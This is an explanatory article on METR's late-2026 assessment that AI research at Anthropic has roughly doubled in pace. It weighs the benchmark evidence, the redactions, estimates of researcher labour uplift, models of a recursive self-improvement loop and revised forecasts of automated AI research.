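AI companies have records of how fast their models improve between releases, how much computing power each model took and how their researchers use AI. These records could show how strong the feedback loop is. Some of this information became public in 2026. The most detailed account is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November.

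METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined test scores for unreleased models, along with figures on training compute, staffing and AI use. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that they neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. The assessment therefore relies on company records and interviews, not on METR's own tests.

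METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most but not all of the team agreed with this conclusion.

### How solid is "twice as fast"?

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

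Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the speed-up of 1.7 times that Anthropic had reported in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model because METR's figure includes newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these unreleased models, called Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training runs finished between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the newer models make it harder to argue that Claude Mythos brought a single jump and that the underlying pace never changed, as one could if only the public models were counted.

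According to Brinsa, the confidence interval reflects uncertainty about each model's score, but not about which models to include. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and most fit the data about equally well. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. This may be because Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, or because it had tuned its earlier models less closely to the tests.

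Toby Ord reached the same figure of 1.4 by a different method. Mythos came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off gain. If the trend line accounts for that gain, the remaining acceleration is smaller. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, relays a reply from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who says that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence and that the test scores were only the part Anthropic let it publish. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result when he checked it against public data, but the check convinced him.

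METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which sceptics had attributed to Anthropic's growing spending on chips. The compute figures are confidential, so readers have to trust METR on this.

The index is also biased towards tasks that a computer can grade. If Anthropic has become better at improving exactly those tasks, the index overstates its general progress. METR adds that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look impressive. The index could also understate progress. Rodriguez cites mathematics, where benchmark scores have not risen much faster even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

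### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. A hiring spree or a research breakthrough could have started it, but would less easily explain why it lasted a year. The timing also fits the view that AI is a cause, since the faster trend began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours.

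This evidence is not conclusive. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up to credit to AI.

METR saw no sign that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, training compute, experiment compute or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This is evidence against the view that experiments or data already limit research so tightly that better AI can't speed it up. But METR changed its view of these bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, so it has little confidence in its latest view. A bottleneck may also appear only once research speeds up enough.

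### What Anthropic left out

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks.

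Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of intelligence explosions who complained that the public report "is missing too much". The magazine also reports that some critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR takes no payment for such work, but it accepts free use of the companies' models, and it acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised the redactions.

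Still, METR disputed its host's public account of the speed-up. Anthropic's public risk report in August put it at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

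The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. The company has to respond when progress is, or soon will be, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed this threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said in a stock-market filing that it has crossed the threshold. This statement makes a large speed-up more credible, though the threshold also covers progress that the company only expects.

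### From doubled progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of a whole company, it must have sped up the individual researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates this *labour uplift*, the factor by which AI tools multiply what a researcher gets done in a given time. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted report.

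She starts with the fact that models improve for two reasons: better software and more training compute. If compute is growing no faster than before, software has to account for the entire speed-up. Let *P* be the overall speed-up and *s* the share of earlier progress that came from software. Software must then improve faster than before by a factor of

1 + (*P* − 1) ÷ *s*

If progress has doubled and software used to supply two-thirds of it, this factor is 2.5. If software supplied half, the factor is 3. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

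Cotra next accounts for experiments, which need computing power as well as labour. She assumes that the two matter equally, and that software progress is proportional to the square root of each. Making software improve 2 to 3 times as fast without extra compute would therefore require a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times, the square of the speedup.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Suppose, for illustration, that hiring and new chips used to double total research effort every two years. If software now improves 2.5 times as fast, effort has to double about every ten months. The uplift would start at about 6 and reach about 10 after six months. Cotra also estimates roughly 10, though she calls the figure very uncertain.

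Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to every researcher experiencing ten days for each day that passes outside. This differs from having ten times as many researchers, who would have to coordinate and would often duplicate one another's work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly defines uplift as everyone thinking, writing and holding meetings faster. Redwood Research considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were providing even a fourfold uplift of this kind in the spring of 2026.

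The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table applies Cotra's first two steps, but not the last, to different overall speed-ups and different weights for labour. The calculations assume that software previously accounted for half of all progress.

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in software | Uplift if labour has two-thirds of the weight | Half the weight | One-third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
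| 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.8 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 5.2 | 9 | 27 |

The top row uses Ord's figure and gives an uplift between 2.4 and 5.8. The middle row is close to what METR's central estimates imply, since 80% of a 90% increase is 72%. The table also shows that a higher uplift doesn't necessarily mean a stronger loop, because if experiments matter more, researchers need a larger uplift to achieve the same overall progress.

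### What researchers say about their own speed

Cotra notes that her figure agrees surprisingly well with what Anthropic's employees report. In informal Slack polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, on average, in October. A few months earlier, when they were using Mythos 5, they had reported about half that.

This agreement is weak support. The employees voted with emoji, and METR treated their answers as very loose evidence. The employees were also describing their own work, and a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected to the small sample and wording of a staff survey, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

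Other surveys produced much lower numbers. In one that METR (2026) published in May, respondents said that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, while their median estimate was that they worked 3 times as fast. The difference suggests that people use AI partly for tasks that are worth doing only because AI has made them quick. The survey came before Anthropic's latest internal models, so it doesn't directly contradict the company's polls.

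The METR researcher Thomas Kwa based another estimate on the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's engineers ship. Kwa (2026) calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree. Anthropic says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. Kwa's result is compatible with Cotra's estimate, but also with an uplift of only 3.

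### Will the speed-up feed on itself?

Cotra expects AI to speed researchers up more as it improves. She writes that the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She calls the extrapolation naive because it assumes the acceleration compounds.

Her last step implies that the uplift in the illustration above would have to rise from about 10 to almost 30 over the next year just to keep software improving at its present rate, and only a larger increase would make progress accelerate. If Anthropic's polls were accurate, the uplift doubled within a few months and is growing more than fast enough. The case for rapid compounding therefore depends on these polls, which are the weakest of the data.

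*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which appeared seven weeks before METR's assessment, estimates whether the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating by itself. Its lead author, Tom Cunningham, also works at METR. The paper measures AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and examines how much each additional point raises the productivity of AI research.

Their model contains two feedback effects. Better algorithms can make the next algorithm easier or harder to find, and they also produce more capable AI, which then helps with the search. The paper expresses each link as an elasticity, and along the second path the links multiply:

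total elasticity = direct effect of algorithms on new discoveries + (effect of AI capability on discoveries × effect of algorithms on AI capability)

Acceleration sustains itself if the total is greater than 1. Using existing data, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this requires each extra point on the index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate from the gains AI engineers report that the increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9% growth makes research 2.4 times as productive, while 15% makes it 4 times as productive.

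By this estimate, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs to accelerate without outside help, which is much more than in Naam's calculation. Cunningham and colleagues stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain. They also see ample evidence that the return has been rising recently, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### How both findings can be true

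METR compared Anthropic's recent pace of progress with its earlier pace, while the company kept hiring people and buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask what would happen if those outside inputs stopped growing. A loop in which AI helps improve AI can fail their test and still double the pace of progress.

As a simplified example, suppose that growth in staff and chips produces one unit of software progress in every round of research. Suppose also that each unit of progress leads to another 0.6 units in the next round, which is 60% of what the loop needs to sustain itself. Progress per round then rises from 1 to 1.6, 1.96 and 2.18, and approaches 2.5. If staff and chips stop growing, each round brings 40% less progress than the one before.

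A loop that can't sustain itself could therefore make software improve 2.5 times as fast, which is the speedup Cotra needs for overall progress to double if software used to supply two-thirds of it. The close match is partly luck, because the 9% figure is rough, but it shows that both findings can be true.

In the same calculation, if each point on the index raised research productivity by 12%, the loop would have 80% of the strength needed to keep speeding up software progress without extra staff or chips. Progress would then level off at five times its original pace. At 15%, it would never level off. The available surveys can't measure this gain to within a few percentage points, so they can't distinguish between these two cases.

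AI companies have better data than they have published. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to disclose how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces. METR saw Anthropic's data on algorithmic efficiency, but Anthropic removed its estimates from the public report.

The paper also distinguishes narrow from broad capabilities. AI might become much better at finding certain optimisations and speed up that part of research without becoming equally useful elsewhere. METR's result, which concerns well-specified tasks, would look much the same whether the gains were narrow or broad. If they are mostly narrow, the acceleration should weaken once the remaining problems require other skills.

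### Fading gains, long cycles and the human range

The data are most informative about whether the gains are fading, and at Anthropic they haven't so far. Progress on the index sped up and stayed fast for about a year, though training compute didn't grow any faster. Unless the lowest estimates in METR's range are right, this is evidence against the view that diminishing returns would immediately cancel out the benefit of AI's help. It doesn't show that progress would continue at this pace if Anthropic stopped adding chips and staff.

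It is harder to judge the length of each cycle, meaning the time it takes for a gain in one model to help produce a gain in the next. Models 2, 3 and 4 finished training within about four months, so Anthropic doesn't need a year to produce a new model. But the runs may have overlapped, and a later model doesn't necessarily use discoveries made with the help of the one before.

The index can't show how long AI will take to cross the human range of research ability, because it doesn't mark the level of an average researcher or of the best one. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, try to fill this gap in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They forecast when AI systems will become good enough that a company would rather rely on them alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

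| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in *research taste* (skill at choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of their full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

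Only the last of the four methods includes further acceleration from automation, and it gives the earliest date. If Lifland and colleagues also assume that AI had sped up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May 2026, the full model gives a later date, because the speed-up would then be growing more slowly than in most of the model's runs.

These five forecasts aren't independent evidence, because they draw on much of the same information from one company and each has to convert test scores or reported productivity into research skill. The group's previous model also failed to predict METR's result. Less than three months earlier, even in its most aggressive version, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November was less than 4%. That failure is a good reason to revise the model, but also not to trust the revised version too much.

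Many other forecasters have shortened their estimates since the report. Patel, the podcaster, had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of these changes but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

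### What AI can do without people

So far, AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs of such contributions.

Anthropic's own index seems to show more independence. By its measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from almost none early in the year. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. The two findings can both be true if Claude leads many ordinary tasks while people still make the most important decisions. A count of tasks can't show whether the remaining 74% is similar work or includes all the hard parts.

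OpenAI is also still working towards an AI researcher. According to The Indian Express, the company says it is making strong progress and aims by March 2028 to have a model that can advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend).
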